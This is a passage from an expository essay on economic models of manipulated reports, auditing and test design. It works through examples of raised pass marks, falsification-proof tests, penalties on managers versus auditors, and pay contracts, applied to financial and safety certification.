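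If one bad signal in ten hides a good result, T is positive only when f exceeds 0.9. When the accounts are less accurate, T becomes positive at a much lower f. For example, if h is 0.4 and f is 0.8, the manager keeps the bonus from an inflated report 40 per cent of the time if the auditor finds the truth and only 20 per cent of the time if he doesn't.

With those figures and C again equal to k, doubling the bonus from $100,000 to $200,000 raises b from 0.11 to 0.23. If the auditor had not responded, b would have risen only to 0.22. His extra effort makes the rise about an eighth larger, whereas in the earlier example it made the rise a tenth smaller. A heavier penalty on the auditor would also backfire here by making him look even harder.

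The reversal occurs only if the auditor can establish the true result and the manager, unlike the one in the running case, does not know it. A manager who had only a poor test result and distrusted the test might welcome closer examination. Ewert and Wagenhofer also consider a stricter public body that penalises any departure from the accounts, even when the auditor can show that the report is true. Enforcement still crowds out auditing in that case, but the reversal disappears because the auditor's evidence no longer protects the manager.

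### Can inflation correct errors?

Ewert and Wagenhofer argue that some inflation makes reports more accurate. In one of their examples, 90 per cent of firms have a good year, and the accounts are wrong for 20 per cent of good years and 20 per cent of bad years. Among 1,000 firms, the accounts show a bad year for 180 of the 900 that had a good one and for 80 of the 100 that had a bad one. So 180 of the 260 bad results, or 69 per cent, are wrong. If managers choose one in ten of the bad results at random and report them as good, they correct 18 reports and falsify 8.

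Whenever more than half of all bad signals are wrong, inflation improves accuracy on average, so enforcement that suppresses it reduces accuracy. In this example, any increase in enforcement makes the certified reports less accurate, whatever the starting level.

Ewert and Wagenhofer measure accuracy by counting the two kinds of error equally. They note that the harm each error does depends on the decision, but maintain that other weights would not change their results qualitatively. For safety reports, however, whether the condition is realistic depends on the weights. If a false certification is four times as bad as a false refusal, the 8 falsified reports do as much harm as 32 false refusals, which is more than the 18 corrections prevent. Inflation then helps only if more than 80 per cent of bad signals are wrong. If a false certification is 100 times as bad, the figure is 99 per cent.

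Bad signals can be that unreliable when the hazard is rare. If 990 of 1,000 systems are safe and a test is wrong 20 per cent of the time in each direction, it fails 198 safe systems and 8 unsafe ones, so about 96 per cent of the failures are false alarms. Ignoring some failures at random would then do more good than harm at a weight of 4, but not at a weight of 100. The argument therefore applies to safety only where most alarms are false and a missed hazard does limited damage.

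Even there, a second test would usually be better than an inflated report. The manager in the model inflates without knowing whether a failing signal is wrong, so she clears good and bad firms in the proportions in which they fail. In the example with 1,000 firms, she makes 9 corrections for every 4 falsifications. A second, independent test with the same error rates would clear 144 of the 180 good firms and 16 of the 80 bad ones, or 9 good firms for every bad one. It would also leave a record of the first failure, which engineers may need to find out what went wrong.

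A manager with reliable private knowledge that a test is wrong could do better than inflate blindly. Ewert and Wagenhofer suggest that she would inflate more when she knew the true result was good and less when she knew it was bad. But she would also want the auditor to look harder, since he would confirm her account. She could get the same correction by openly disputing the test, if the auditor was willing to listen.

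### What changed in the published version

These results come from the April 2016 working paper. In 2019, the *Journal of Accounting Research* published a version with a different emphasis, titled *Effects of Increasing Enforcement on Financial Reporting Quality and Audit Quality*. The new title replaces "firm value" with "audit quality". In the abstract, Ewert and Wagenhofer (2019) still state that stronger enforcement always reduces inflation and that auditing and enforcement reinforce each other when enforcement is weak.

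In their drafts of December 2015 and April 2016, Ewert and Wagenhofer wrote that auditing and enforcement "are substitutes under strong enforcement". By 2019 they had weakened this to "can be substitutes". Whether stronger enforcement improves reports and audits now depends on the riskiness of the business, the properties of its accounts, how much more the auditor examines than the public body does, and which instrument the government uses to strengthen enforcement. Crowding out is therefore better treated as a possibility to check for than as a general rule.

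Both drafts gave inflation that corrects errors as a main reason for doubting strong enforcement, but the published abstract mentions neither this kind of inflation nor the owner's gains and losses. In the working paper, stronger enforcement always reduces inflation if "stronger" means a higher f, but a heavier penalty on the auditor increases inflation when T is positive. The finding about pay is better supported, since anyone who accepts the two response equations can derive it from the fact that the auditor looks harder only if he expects more inflation.

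## When does a higher pass mark make inflation normal?

So far the auditor has judged each report after receiving it. Many certifiers instead publish a pass mark first, and managers then decide whether to aim for it. An auditor who expects managers to inflate their scores can set the mark higher to allow for that.

Suppose a test produces a score that equals the system's true level of safety, unless the manager adds to it. Each added point costs her c, and passing earns her s. If her true level is x and the pass mark is M, she has to add M − x points. She does so if the cost, c(M − x), is no more than s, so she passes whenever

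x ≥ M − s/c

The ratio s/c is the widest gap that a manager will close by inflating. To certify exactly the systems at or above a required level R, the auditor should set the pass mark at R + s/c.

Suppose the required level is 70, with s = 2 and c = 0.5. Money is in units of $50,000, so the bonus is the familiar $100,000. Managers will inflate by up to 4 points, so a mark of 70 passes systems whose true level is as low as 66. A mark of 74 passes only systems that are truly at 70 or above, but every manager whose system is between 70 and 74 has to inflate to pass. If the bonus doubles, managers will inflate by up to 8 points, and the mark has to rise to 78 to keep out systems below 70.

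The table assumes 1,200 systems spread evenly between 40 and 100, or 20 for each point on the scale. Half of them are safe.

| Bonus s | Pass mark | Lowest true level certified | Inflated reports | Unsafe systems certified | Share of certified reports that are inflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 66 | 80 | 80 | 12% |
| 2 | 74 | 70 | 80 | 0 | 13% |
| 4 | 74 | 66 | 160 | 80 | 24% |
| 4 | 78 | 70 | 160 | 0 | 27% |

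In this example, the higher bonus produces more inflated reports, but the higher mark does not. The mark changes which managers inflate their reports. At a mark of 70, with the original bonus, every inflated report comes from an unsafe system. When the mark is 74, they all come from safe systems, so certifying one is no longer a mistake.

Oddly, a public body that punishes inflation would then catch only managers whose systems are safe. If its penalties raised the cost of inflating by a point from 0.5 to 1 and the pass mark stayed at 74, managers would inflate by at most 2 points, and the 40 systems between 70 and 72 would fail.

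The correct decisions also cost managers money. With the original bonus and a mark of 74, managers spend $4 million in total on inflating their scores. With the doubled bonus and a mark of 78, they spend $16 million, because twice as many of them inflate and each adds twice as many points on average. A manager whose true score is exactly 70 spends her whole bonus on inflating, so she gains nothing from the certificate.

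### Managers who will not inflate

Suppose one manager in five refuses to inflate the reported safety level. At a mark of 74, the auditor turns away 16 honest managers whose systems are safe. At a mark of 70, he certifies those 16 systems, but also 64 unsafe ones whose managers inflate. If certifying an unsafe system is four times as bad as refusing a safe one, 74 is the better mark unless more than 80 per cent of managers are honest. If it is 100 times as bad, 74 is better unless more than about 99 per cent are honest.

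An auditor who cares mainly about catching unsafe systems will therefore accept failing honest managers, almost regardless of how many there are. Those managers lose their bonuses for reporting accurately, while colleagues who inflate their reports on identical systems get theirs. A high mark makes inflation normal in the sense that managers must inflate their reports to get certificates their systems deserve.

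Keeping the mark secret removes this unfairness. Suppose the auditor draws the mark at random between 70 and 74 after the manager has submitted her score. Each point she adds within that range raises her chance of passing by a quarter, which is worth 0.5 to her, but it also costs her 0.5, so she gains nothing by inflating. A manager at 72 has an even chance of earning 2, or 1 on average. She is no worse off than under a published mark of 74, where she would spend 1 on adding two points and earn 2 for certain, for a net gain of 1.

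No unsafe system passes under the secret mark, but half of the 80 systems between 70 and 74 fail, and all 80 would have passed under the published mark if their managers had inflated. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) sets out the case for schemes that nobody has a reason to falsify, which spare people the burden of falsifying and, in a phrase from Pathak and Sönmez, "level the playing field". Here, giving managers no reason to falsify means refusing 40 safe systems.

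The auditor also has to stick to the mark he drew. If nobody inflates, he knows that a system scoring 71 is safe, and he will be tempted to certify it even when he drew a mark of 73. Once managers expect him to give in, the effective mark is 70 again and they gain by inflating their scores.

Managers may also differ in how much it costs them to inflate. Suppose each point of inflation costs half of them 0.5 and the other half only 0.25, so the second group will close a gap of up to 8 points. A mark of 74 then certifies 40 unsafe systems from the second group, while a mark of 78 refuses 40 safe systems from the first. Each one-point rise between those marks prevents ten unsafe certifications but causes ten more refusals of safe systems. An auditor who considers certifying an unsafe system four times as bad as refusing a safe one therefore sets the mark at 78 to offset the second group's inflation,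 and the first group must meet the same mark.

A higher bonus makes the auditor's decisions worse when managers differ, whereas it only cost money when they were all alike. Doubling the bonus widens the two gaps to 8 and 16 points, and at the best pass mark, 86, the auditor refuses 80 safe systems instead of 40.

### The best test when managers can falsify

A pass mark is only one kind of test. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) looked for the best test of any kind. Their leading example is vehicle emissions, where manufacturers have used "defeat devices", software that cuts a car's emissions only during tests. The theory is general and was not derived for profit reports.

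The regulator announces a test and commits to it. She gains from approving a car that meets the limit, and gains more the cleaner it is, but loses from approving one that does not. The manufacturer wants approval whatever the car emits. It knows how the test works and can secretly falsify the result at a cost that rises with the gap between the true and false results. Perez-Richet and Skreta also assume that falsifying in one large step costs no more than taking two smaller steps to the same result. A fixed cost per point meets this condition, but a cost that rose with the square of the gap would not.

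If falsification costs enough relative to the value of approval, the best test has a raised pass mark. This works only if the scale extends far enough above the requirement. If scores in the safety example stop at 100, the mark can rise by at most 30 points, which is enough for bonuses up to 15, or $750,000.

Suppose the bonus is 20, or $1 million, so managers will close a gap of up to 40 points. Even with a pass mark of 100, every system above 60 would then pass, including 200 unsafe ones. Under the best test, a certificate is still certain only at a score of 100. Each point below 100 lowers the chance by 2.5 percentage points, so the chance is 50 per cent at a score of 80, 12.5 per cent at 65 and zero at 60.

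A manager whose system is at 65 can report that score and earn 2.5 on average. She can also spend 17.5 to inflate the score to 100 and collect 20, which leaves her the same 2.5. She has no reason to inflate, and if all the managers with unsafe systems report their true scores, about 25 of those systems pass instead of 200. The auditor deliberately certifies some systems he would rather refuse, because the small chance of passing keeps their managers from faking a perfect score.

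Managers with safe systems face the same tie, but the test works only if they break it the other way, by inflating to 100. The auditor can ensure this by slightly lowering the chance of a certificate for scores between 70 and 100. Every safe system then passes. If he instead certified every score of 70 or more, every manager in the example would submit at least 70. Guaranteeing a pass only at the top of the scale works because managers with safe systems start closer to it and can fake the rest more easily.

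Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that every optimal test induces at least this much falsification. This result is unusual in economics, where theorists often rely on the revelation principle, under which anything a scheme can achieve when people lie, another scheme can achieve when they tell the truth. The principle fails here because lying is costly, and the test uses those costs to separate safe systems from unsafe ones.

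If the bonus is larger still, and the auditor would refuse every system if there were no test, even a perfect score cannot guarantee a certificate. If it did, managers with very unsafe systems would find it worthwhile to fake a perfect score. As a result, some safe systems also fail.

Decisions in this model depend only on the ratio of the cost of falsification to the reward, so raising pay has the same effect as lowering that cost. At moderate pay, managers bear the cost of inflation and the auditor makes no mistakes. In one of Perez-Richet and Skreta's examples, the manufacturer may lose more than half of what it would have earned if nobody could falsify, while the regulator loses nothing. At higher pay, the auditor passes some unsafe systems, and at very high pay it rejects some safe ones.

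The regulator has to commit to the test, but she gains nothing more by also committing to her decision. She sees only an "approve" or "reject" result, and she is willing to follow it because cars with an "approve" result are worth approving on average. Likewise, an auditor who never sees the exact score can't be tempted to pass an accurate 73.

### When the auditor can see the falsification

A regulator who can observe how much a manufacturer falsifies can do better, but not with a pass-fail test. Suppose a manufacturer submits 1,000 car models, of which 300 are clean, and falsifying costs nothing. Suppose also that approving a dirty model is as bad as approving a clean one is good. Under a perfectly accurate pass-fail test, the manufacturer would pass off 300 of its 700 dirty models as clean. The regulator would break even by approving the 600 that passed, so she would gain nothing from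 the test.

Perez-Richet and Skreta add a middle grade. With no falsification, the test gives the top grade to 200 clean models, the middle grade to 100 clean and 100 dirty models, and the bottom grade to the remaining 600. The regulator just breaks even on the middle grade and approves it, so the manufacturer gets 400 approvals. If the manufacturer disguised 300 dirty models, 200 of them would get the top grade. But the middle grade would then contain more dirty models than clean ones, and the regulator would stop approving it. The manufacturer would still get 400 approvals, all from the top grade.

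The regulator gets two thirds of the benefit of a perfect test, even though falsifying takes no money or effort. If she could not see the falsification, she could learn nothing from any test. This is a reason for a safety auditor to find out how a manager prepared for a test as well as the score.

### Giving the score less weight

Some decisions are matters of degree. For example, a regulator might let a plant run harder the safer it appears to be. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study how strongly such a decision should respond to a score that people can manipulate. Their examples are search rankings, product reviews and admissions tests, not safety or profit.

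In their model, a manager's score is

x = η + mwγ

where η is the score she would get without manipulation, m is the stakes, w is the weight the regulator gives the score, and γ is the manager's ability to game it. The regulator wants her decision to be as close to η as possible. If everyone had the same γ, she could subtract the inflation and lose nothing, much as a raised pass mark allows for managers who all inflate by the same amount. When γ varies, a high score may come from a safe plant or from a skilled manipulator.

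Suppose η and γ are unrelated, each with a variance of 1, and m is 1. A regulator who ignores manipulation gives the score a weight of 1. Once managers respond, her squared error averages 1, no better than if she had ignored the score. If she keeps re-estimating the weight from new data, she settles at 0.68 and the error falls to 0.32. But the best weight is 0.59, with an error of 0.29.

A weight of 0.68 is the best response to the scores it produces, so reducing it slightly does almost no direct harm. The reduction noticeably lowers manipulation, which makes the scores more informative. But at a weight of 0.59, the scores are good enough to justify a weight of 0.74, so the regulator will want to rely on them more heavily. If managers expect her to, they will go back to manipulating. She therefore needs to be able to commit to the lower weight.

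Higher stakes call for less weight. If m doubles, the best weight falls from 0.59 to 0.42, and the weight the regulator reaches by re-estimating falls from 0.68 to 0.50. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight always falls as stakes rise if skilled manipulators are at least as good as everyone else at what the score is meant to measure. But they may well be worse. Frankel and Kartik suggest that sellers who buy fake reviews also tend to cut corners on their products, and managers who inflate their safety reports could likewise tend to neglect safety. In that case, inflation brings good and bad scores closer together, so the best weight first rises with the stakes, to separate the scores again, and then falls.

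Frankel and Kartik also describe a related model by Ian Ball, in which an intermediary combines several manipulable measures into one score. The intermediary can commit to a formula but cannot control what the decision-maker does with the score. Ball also finds that, under certain conditions, a decision-maker with full commitment would respond less strongly to every measure than one who keeps re-estimating.

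Raising the pass mark works when the auditor can predict how far each manager will inflate the score, while giving the score less weight helps when he can't, which is Frankel and Kartik's case. A safety auditor is closer to their case when managers differ widely in their skill at passing tests, although a yes-or-no certificate leaves him no direct way to give a score less weight.

### Several tests, and tests over time

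Safety usually involves more than one requirement. Qiu and Shan (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, study a principal who tests for two qualities and wants to select as many qualified people as possible without selecting any unqualified ones. For most of the paper, they assume that the cost of changing both results at once is the straight-line distance between the true pair of results and the false pair.

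With the original bonus, an auditor who requires 70 on two scales would have to set the pass mark at 74 on each to exclude a system that falls just short on one. But a system at 71 on both is safe, and it is 3 points below each pass mark. The straight-line distance to passing is about 4.2 points, and its manager will inflate the scores by at most 4, so the system fails. Raising the pass marks on several scales therefore hurts systems that meet every requirement by a small margin.

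Qiu and Shan find that an easier procedure can partly make up for such strict tests. When people can only manipulate their results, the best procedure is to give the tests one after another in a fixed order. A bank could then buy liquid assets before a liquidity test and sell them before a leverage test. This apparent loophole also helps qualified banks pass tests that are stricter than the real requirements.

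The case for a pass mark above the requirement depends on the added points being fake. When people can raise their results only by real improvement, the best tests match the true requirements, and the principal gives both tests at the same time so that everyone has to meet both requirements at once. In the single-score example, a mark of 70 would lead managers whose systems score between 66 and 70 to improve them to 70, while a mark of 74 would needlessly discourage them.

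An auditor can also keep testing until he is sure. In *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026), a principal keeps a candidate on probation and chooses how hard to look for a conclusive pass or a conclusive failure. A bad candidate can imitate a good one, but imitation is a burden for as long as it lasts. If the tests are too powerful, imitation becomes worthwhile and the tests stop revealing anything.

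For example, suppose a manager with an unsafe system would gain $100,000 from a certificate and lose $100,000 from a refusal, compared with what she expects if she keeps waiting. Imitating a safe system costs her $10,000 a month. She will imitate one if the monthly chances of a conclusive pass and a conclusive failure add up to more than about 10 per cent. To prevent this, an auditor who looks only for passes would need ten months on average to certify a safe system. If both stakes doubled, he would need twenty, so higher pay here leads to longer delays rather than a higher pass mark.

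Cetemen and Dilmé find that a principal who cannot commit usually looks for only one kind of evidence at a time, and searches less intensely as probation continues. If imitation is easy and delay is harmful, she decides immediately and risks a mistake. A principal who can commit tests equally intensely throughout. If she is looking for failures, she keeps withholding approval even when she is almost certain that the candidate is good, whereas a principal who cannot commit would approve the candidate at that point.

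### Keeping the tolerance vague

An auditor who cannot commit to a mark can still be vague about what he will accept. Matsuno shows how with the model described earlier from *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma*, in which an auditor has a preferred figure and a fixed tolerance. In Matsuno's example, the figure is the value of a rarely traded asset. The manager knows only that the auditor's figure is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 9, and that his tolerance is 1. The auditor's loss is again the squared difference, or 1 if he rejects the report.

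If the auditor says nothing, the manager reports 8. Any report between 2 and 8 has a one-in-four chance of acceptance, so she picks the highest. Above 8, the chance falls too quickly for a higher report to benefit her. The auditor's average loss is 0.83. If he tells her his exact figure, she uses the whole tolerance and his loss is always 1, so he does better by saying nothing.

Matsuno shows that the auditor does best by dividing the scale into five equal ranges and telling the manager which one contains his figure. If he says "between 4.2 and 5.8", she reports 5.2, the highest value that he is certain to accept. His average loss falls to 0.25. Her reports exceed his figure by 0.2 on average, compared with 1 when he tells her the exact figure, and he never has to reject one.

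Matsuno applies the same reasoning to the Federal Reserve's stress tests of banks, where critics and officials have debated how much of its models the Fed should keep secret. A bank that knows exactly how the Fed will assess it may prepare for the test instead of becoming sounder. The argument extends only partly to safety because the manager in the running case has private information, while the manager in the main model has none. Matsuno reports that private information of this kind weakens the auditor's influence.

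Citing Cipriano and colleagues, Matsuno notes that more than 99 per cent of public companies in the United States receive a clean audit opinion, meaning that the auditor accepts their accounts as they stand. Matsuno uses the model to argue that this may partly reflect vague guidance, which leads managers to bring their reports within the acceptable range before the auditor has to decide. The high rate therefore does not necessarily mean that auditors are lenient.

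The acceptance rate alone does not show which explanation is right. In the example, an auditor with half the tolerance who divided the scale into eleven ranges instead of five would also accept every report, as would an auditor who accepted anything. Auditors' conversations with clients are confidential, so there is little direct evidence about the guidance managers receive. Matsuno suggests looking instead at how often companies later have to correct their published accounts.

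## Would penalties or different pay do better than a stricter auditor?

A penalty on the manager can reduce false certifications and false refusals at the same time, which a stricter threshold cannot do. In the running case, the penalty raises v, the difficulty of inflating a report. For the manager with a bonus of $214,000, the best threshold was 0.89. If v doubles to $400,000, the rate of inflation falls from 0.20 to 0.13 and the auditor can lower his threshold to 0.68. He then refuses 9 per cent of accurate reports instead of 13 per cent, and certifies 3.3 per cent of unsafe systems instead of 3.7 per cent.

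That auditor, however, is given his test scores, so he relaxes his standard without looking any less carefully. An auditor who has to gather his own evidence may look less carefully once he expects managers to inflate their reports less, and then a penalty on managers can do harm.

### More inflated and more informative

Patterson and colleagues work out this response for profit reports. In their model, the manager receives a share of the firm's market price. She knows the true profit and how far she can overstate it before the penalties start to bother her. This amount varies between managers, and neither the auditor nor the market can see it. Her penalty rises with the square of any overstatement beyond that amount.

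The auditor reads the report and then decides how hard to look. If he detects the inflation, the market learns the true profit and prices the firm accordingly. If he misses it, he is liable for L dollars per dollar of overstatement, and the market has to judge the firm by the report. Detecting inflation with probability g costs him kg²/2, so his best choice is

g = (L/k) × (the overstatement he expects after reading the report)

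Suppose the manager gets 10 cents for each dollar of market value. The amount she can overstate without feeling a penalty averages $500,000, and exceeding it by $1 million costs her $50,000. The auditor is liable for 50 cents per dollar, and k is $1 million. True profit and the tolerated amount vary equally between firms. The table's last column measures informativeness as the share of variation in reports that comes from true profit.

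| | Average inflation | Chance of detection | Average undetected inflation | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $850,000 | 43% | $490,000 | 59% |
| Manager's penalty doubled | $680,000 | 34% | $450,000 | 55% |
| Auditor's liability doubled | $700,000 | 70% | $210,000 | 63% |
| Manager's pay sensitivity doubled | $1.11 million | 56% | $490,000 | 63% |

Doubling the manager's penalty lowers inflation by a fifth. The auditor's effort also falls by a fifth, because it is proportional to the inflation he expects, so undetected inflation falls by only 8 per cent. Doubling the auditor's liability lowers inflation by almost as much and cuts undetected inflation by more than half. Patterson and colleagues prove that inflation, audit effort and informativeness move in these directions generally, under assumptions that make managers overstate profit in nearly all cases.

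In the last row, readers learn more from the reports even though the reports are more inflated. Readers who know the average inflation can subtract it, but they are misled by the part that differs between managers for reasons they cannot see.

The auditor reduces that part by examining higher reports more closely. A manager whose profit really is high has less to fear from this than one whose report is high only because she doesn't mind inflating it, since the market will price a firm at its true profit if the auditor finds it. At the starting point, an extra dollar of true profit therefore raises a report by 1.2 times as much as an extra dollar of tolerated inflation. Higher pay increases the ratio to 1.31, because managers care more about the price and the auditor is more alert. A heavier penalty on managers lowers it to 1.11. If the chance of detection were the same for every report, the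 ratio would be 1 and informativeness would stay at 50 per cent, whatever the pay or the penalty.

The result about managers' penalties depends heavily on which hidden trait varies between managers. In this model, they differ in how much inflation they tolerate. A heavier penalty pulls the report towards the true profit plus that tolerated amount, so even an enormous penalty would leave average inflation at $500,000. Fischer and Verrecchia, in an earlier model without an outside auditor, assumed instead that managers differ in how much they gain from a high share price. A heavier penalty then makes reports more informative, because those differences affect the reports less. A penalty that changed how much inflation managers tolerate could also do better than the table suggests.

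Readers also have to subtract the inflation from the reported safety level. Investors may well do so, but a regulator who compares the uncorrected level with a fixed limit would be worse off with the more inflated reports.

### Penalising the manager or the auditor

Singh and Larkin reach a related conclusion about profit reports when the auditor chooses how strict to be. They find that raising the penalties on managers who overstate earnings can reduce audit quality and harm investors, while raising the penalties on auditors who certify overstated results does not harm investors. An earlier paper by Singh explains that penalties on managers improve their incentives but may worsen the auditor's, and that investors can lose if the auditor's oversight becomes lax enough.

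The response equations in Ewert and Wagenhofer's model show how large this effect can be. Suppose 500 firms have bad years, their accounts are never wrong, and the public body finds half of all discrepancies. The bonus is $3 million and v is $200,000, so inflating is very attractive. An enforcement action costs the auditor $4 million, and k is $1 million.

| | Inflated reports | Audit effort g | Inflated reports the auditor misses |
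|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 403 | 0.89 | 43 |
| Inflating ten times as costly for the manager | 178 | 0.53 | 85 |
| Auditor's penalty doubled | 157 | 0.96 | 7 |
| Both changes | 108 | 0.71 | 31 |

Making the manager's penalty for inflating reports ten times as large cuts the number of inflated reports by more than half, but the auditor misses twice as many because he no longer expects to find much. Combining this change with a heavier penalty on the auditor also gives a worse result than the heavier auditor penalty alone.

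The harm occurs only when inflation is common and the auditor responds strongly to it. If inflating became 100 times as costly, the auditor would miss only 29 reports. If an enforcement action cost him $1 million instead of $4 million, heavier penalties on managers would always reduce the number he missed.

In both Patterson and colleagues' model and Ewert and Wagenhofer's, the auditor has less to find when managers are deterred from inflating their reports, but raising his own liability gives him more reason to look for any given amount of inflation. That is a fairly strong argument for penalising auditors, but neither model lets an auditor protect himself by refusing accurate reports, as the auditor in the running case often does when he stands to lose a lot from a false certification. In Singh and Larkin's model the auditor can also refuse accurate reports, and they still find that penalising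 him for certifying overstated results does not harm investors.

Chicago Booth's *Mandated Financial Disclosure Leads to Fewer Innovative Companies* credits the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law passed in 2002 after several accounting scandals, with improving financial reporting, partly by making top executives personally accountable. But the law also strengthened the audit committees that oversee auditors, so it is hard to tell how much the penalties on managers contributed.

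Managers can also respond to penalties without becoming more honest. The Becker Friedman Institute points out that they can meet short-term profit targets by misreporting or by distorting real investment. A penalty on misreporting leaves them free to distort investment. Similarly, a plant manager who is afraid to falsify her accident figures could give the dangerous work to contractors whose accidents are not included in those figures.

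A government could penalise the owners instead. In a study of corporate tax evasion, Crocker and Slemrod found that penalties on the responsible manager are more likely to work than penalties on shareholders. Shareholders can pass their penalty on to the manager only through her pay contract, which controls her behaviour imperfectly.

### Lenient enforcement and rewards for good reports

A firm may inflate its reports because it expects lenient treatment or because someone rewards it for good results. Bleibtreu, Königsgruber and Yang (2026), in *Corporate Political Connections, Auditor Choice, and Financial Reporting Quality*, a preliminary manuscript, separate these motives for firms with political connections. Officials may overlook inflation up to some amount λ, or they may allocate contracts and subsidies according to reported profit. In their model the manager overstates profit by

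λ + P(1 + p) / (K√S)

Here p is the official reward per dollar of reported profit, and K measures the manager's penalty. P measures how accurately others can predict the leniency, and S is the auditor's exposure to penalties divided by his cost of gathering evidence.

Each dollar of leniency inflates the reported safety level by a dollar. Rewards also inflate it, but less when the manager faces a heavy penalty or the auditor has a strong reason to gather evidence.

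Openness about leniency leads the manager to inflate the report more. The auditor gathers evidence until his estimate of profit reaches a precision of √S, counting what he already knows. If √S is 10, and general knowledge of profit and of leniency each contribute 1, he must supply the other 8 through his own work. If leniency becomes four times as predictable, he needs to supply only 5. He then relies more on the manager's report, so the manager gains more by inflating it, and inflation beyond λ quadruples.

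For a given S, however, a larger reward for the manager does not make this auditor look harder. Everyone knows the size of the reward, so the auditor can subtract the inflation it causes and is penalized only for the error that remains. In Patterson and colleagues' model, the auditor is liable for the whole overstatement, including the part everyone expected. Whether higher pay for the manager leads to closer auditing therefore depends partly on whether the auditor is liable for predictable inflation.

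### Contracts that tolerate inflation

An owner who can choose the pay contract might try to remove the manager's motive to inflate the reported safety level. But Crocker and Slemrod showed that pay based on reported profit cannot produce both maximum profit and honest reports, which limits what the owner can achieve. How much the owner loses depends on the manager's stake in the firm.

In the worked example, profit lies between 0 and 1, where 1 could stand for $1 million. If the manager owns none of the firm, profit under the best contract averages $275,000 and she overstates it by an average of $193,000. If she owns half, profit averages $336,000 and the average overstatement falls to $60,000, because her stake gives her a reason to work and the owner can offer a bonus that rises less steeply with reported profit. If she owns the whole firm, profit averages $382,000 and she reports it honestly.

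In this model, a reader who knows the contract can infer the true profit from the report, so nobody is deceived. The owner loses because the manager works less than she should and spends resources on exaggeration.

Sun's *Executive Compensation and Earnings Management Under Moral Hazard* gives a simpler condition for when an owner has to tolerate inflated reports. Suppose hard work costs the manager $30,000 and raises the chance of a good result from 40 to 70 per cent. She will work hard only if a good result pays her at least $100,000 more than a bad one, because $30,000 divided by 0.3 is $100,000. She will report a bad result honestly only if that difference is no greater than the cost of inflating the report. If inflating it costs her $60,000, no bonus can make her both work hard and report honestly.

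Sun also assumes that only some managers get an opportunity to inflate, and that the owner cannot tell which. A manager who may be able to disguise a bad result has less reason to avoid one, so the owner has to offer a larger bonus. If half of managers get the opportunity, the bonus in the example has to rise from $100,000 to $140,000. If a penalty then raises the cost of inflating to $80,000, a bonus of $120,000 is enough. (These figures leave out the manager's dislike of risk, which Sun includes.) Where inflation is common, large bonuses may therefore be partly a response to the opportunity to inflate, as well as a reason for managers to do it.

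Lauzier (2021), in *Ex-post moral hazard and manipulation-proof contracts*, shows that whether the best contract involves inflation depends on how the cost of manipulation rises. Lauzier studies an entrepreneur who can secretly borrow to make profit look higher, but the pass-mark example illustrates the reasoning. In that example, a manager earned $100,000 for a score of 70 and could inflate her score for $25,000 a point. A manager at 68 would spend $50,000 on two points and keep the other $50,000.

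The owner could instead pay $50,000 for a score of 68, $75,000 for 69 and $25,000 for 67. Each additional point would then add $25,000 to the manager's pay and cost $25,000 to fake, so she would gain nothing by inflating her score. Every manager would end up with the same amount as before and have the same reason to improve her system, but nobody would waste money on inflation. Lauzier proves that the best contract never leads to manipulation when each unit of manipulation costs the same.

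The solution can fail if small exaggerations are cheap and large ones expensive. Suppose inflating a score by one point costs $6,250, two points $25,000, three $56,250 and four $100,000. A manager at 67 would then keep $43,750 after inflating her score to 70. But if the owner pays $43,750 for a score of 67, a manager at 66 can spend $6,250 to inflate her score by one point and collect that payment. In such cases, the best contract sometimes allows manipulation, because preventing it would reduce the manager's effort too much. The running case is one of these, since the first small step towards inflation costs almost nothing.

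These contracts are designed to serve only the people who sign them. An inflated profit report mainly wastes the firm's money in the models by Lauzier and by Crocker and Slemrod, but an inflated safety report can lead to a dangerous system being used. An owner who does not bear the harm from such a system will tolerate more inflation than the public should.

### Letting hard-working managers inflate

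*Lying to Speak the Truth* (Povel and Strobl, 2023) shows that the gain from letting unlucky managers improve their reports requires a contract that rewards inflation only for managers who worked hard.

Suppose the final result is good 80 per cent of the time if the manager works and 20 per cent if she does not. An early report predicts that result correctly 80 per cent of the time. The owner wants her to work whenever working costs her $60,000 or less. If he prevents all inflation of the report, he can pay her $100,000 for a good final result and ignore the report, which adds nothing once he knows the result. A manager who works then has expected pay of $80,000.

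The owner can instead pay the manager about $96,600 only if both the report and the final result are good, and set the firm's internal controls so that inflating the report costs her about $5,700. A manager who worked but got a bad report still has an even chance of a good final result, so inflating is worth about $48,300 to her and she does it. A manager who did not work has only a 6 per cent chance, so inflating is worth no more than the $5,700 it would cost her. A good report is therefore stronger evidence that the manager worked, and the owner's average payment to managers who worked falls to $77,300.

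The two conditions have to apply together, because if the owner paid one bonus for the report and another for the final result, an idle manager would gain as much from inflating the report as a hard-working one. Povel and Strobl suggest that this may help explain why some managers receive shares only after meeting a performance target, since the value of those shares depends on both meeting the target and the firm's later success.

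The saving in the example is only about 3 per cent, and it assumes that inflated reports do the firm no harm. Povel and Strobl find that the owner should prevent all manipulation when hard work is very productive or when manipulation is likely to reduce the firm's cash flow a lot. Work that prevents disasters is very productive, so the model gives little support for tolerating inflated safety reports.

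### Pay that waits for the truth

The contract that ignores the report is an extreme form of deferred pay. If the owner can wait for the true result, and the manager does not mind the risk or the delay, the owner can base pay on that result and remove any reason to inflate the report. The conflict Sun describes between effort and honesty arises because the owner has to pay before he learns the true result.

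Firms defer pay by making managers wait before they can sell their shares. *Managers Pay Duration and Voluntary Disclosures* starts from the concern that a short wait may not align managers' interests with those of shareholders. It focuses on forecasts of bad news, because managers usually publish good news promptly but are reluctant to publish bad news.

With a clawback, the firm pays the manager immediately and recovers the money if the report turns out to be false. Crocker and Slemrod describe several early attempts. Nortel, a Canadian telecommunications company, paid selected officers more than $50 million in bonuses after reporting a profit for the first half of 2003. It later corrected its accounts and dismissed its chief executive and seven other executives. A dozen executives who had no part in the manipulation agreed to return $8.6 million, and Nortel sued three former executives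 for another $10.4 million. In 2006 an Alabama court ordered Richard Scrushy, the former chief executive of HealthSouth, to repay $47.8 million.

Such recoveries were rare at the time. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act required chief executives and chief financial officers to return bonuses if misconduct led their company to correct its accounts, even if they were not personally responsible. But the Act did not define misconduct, and two federal courts ruled that shareholders could not sue under this provision. Crocker and Slemrod concluded that, until very recently, American pay contracts could not effectively depend on true profit.

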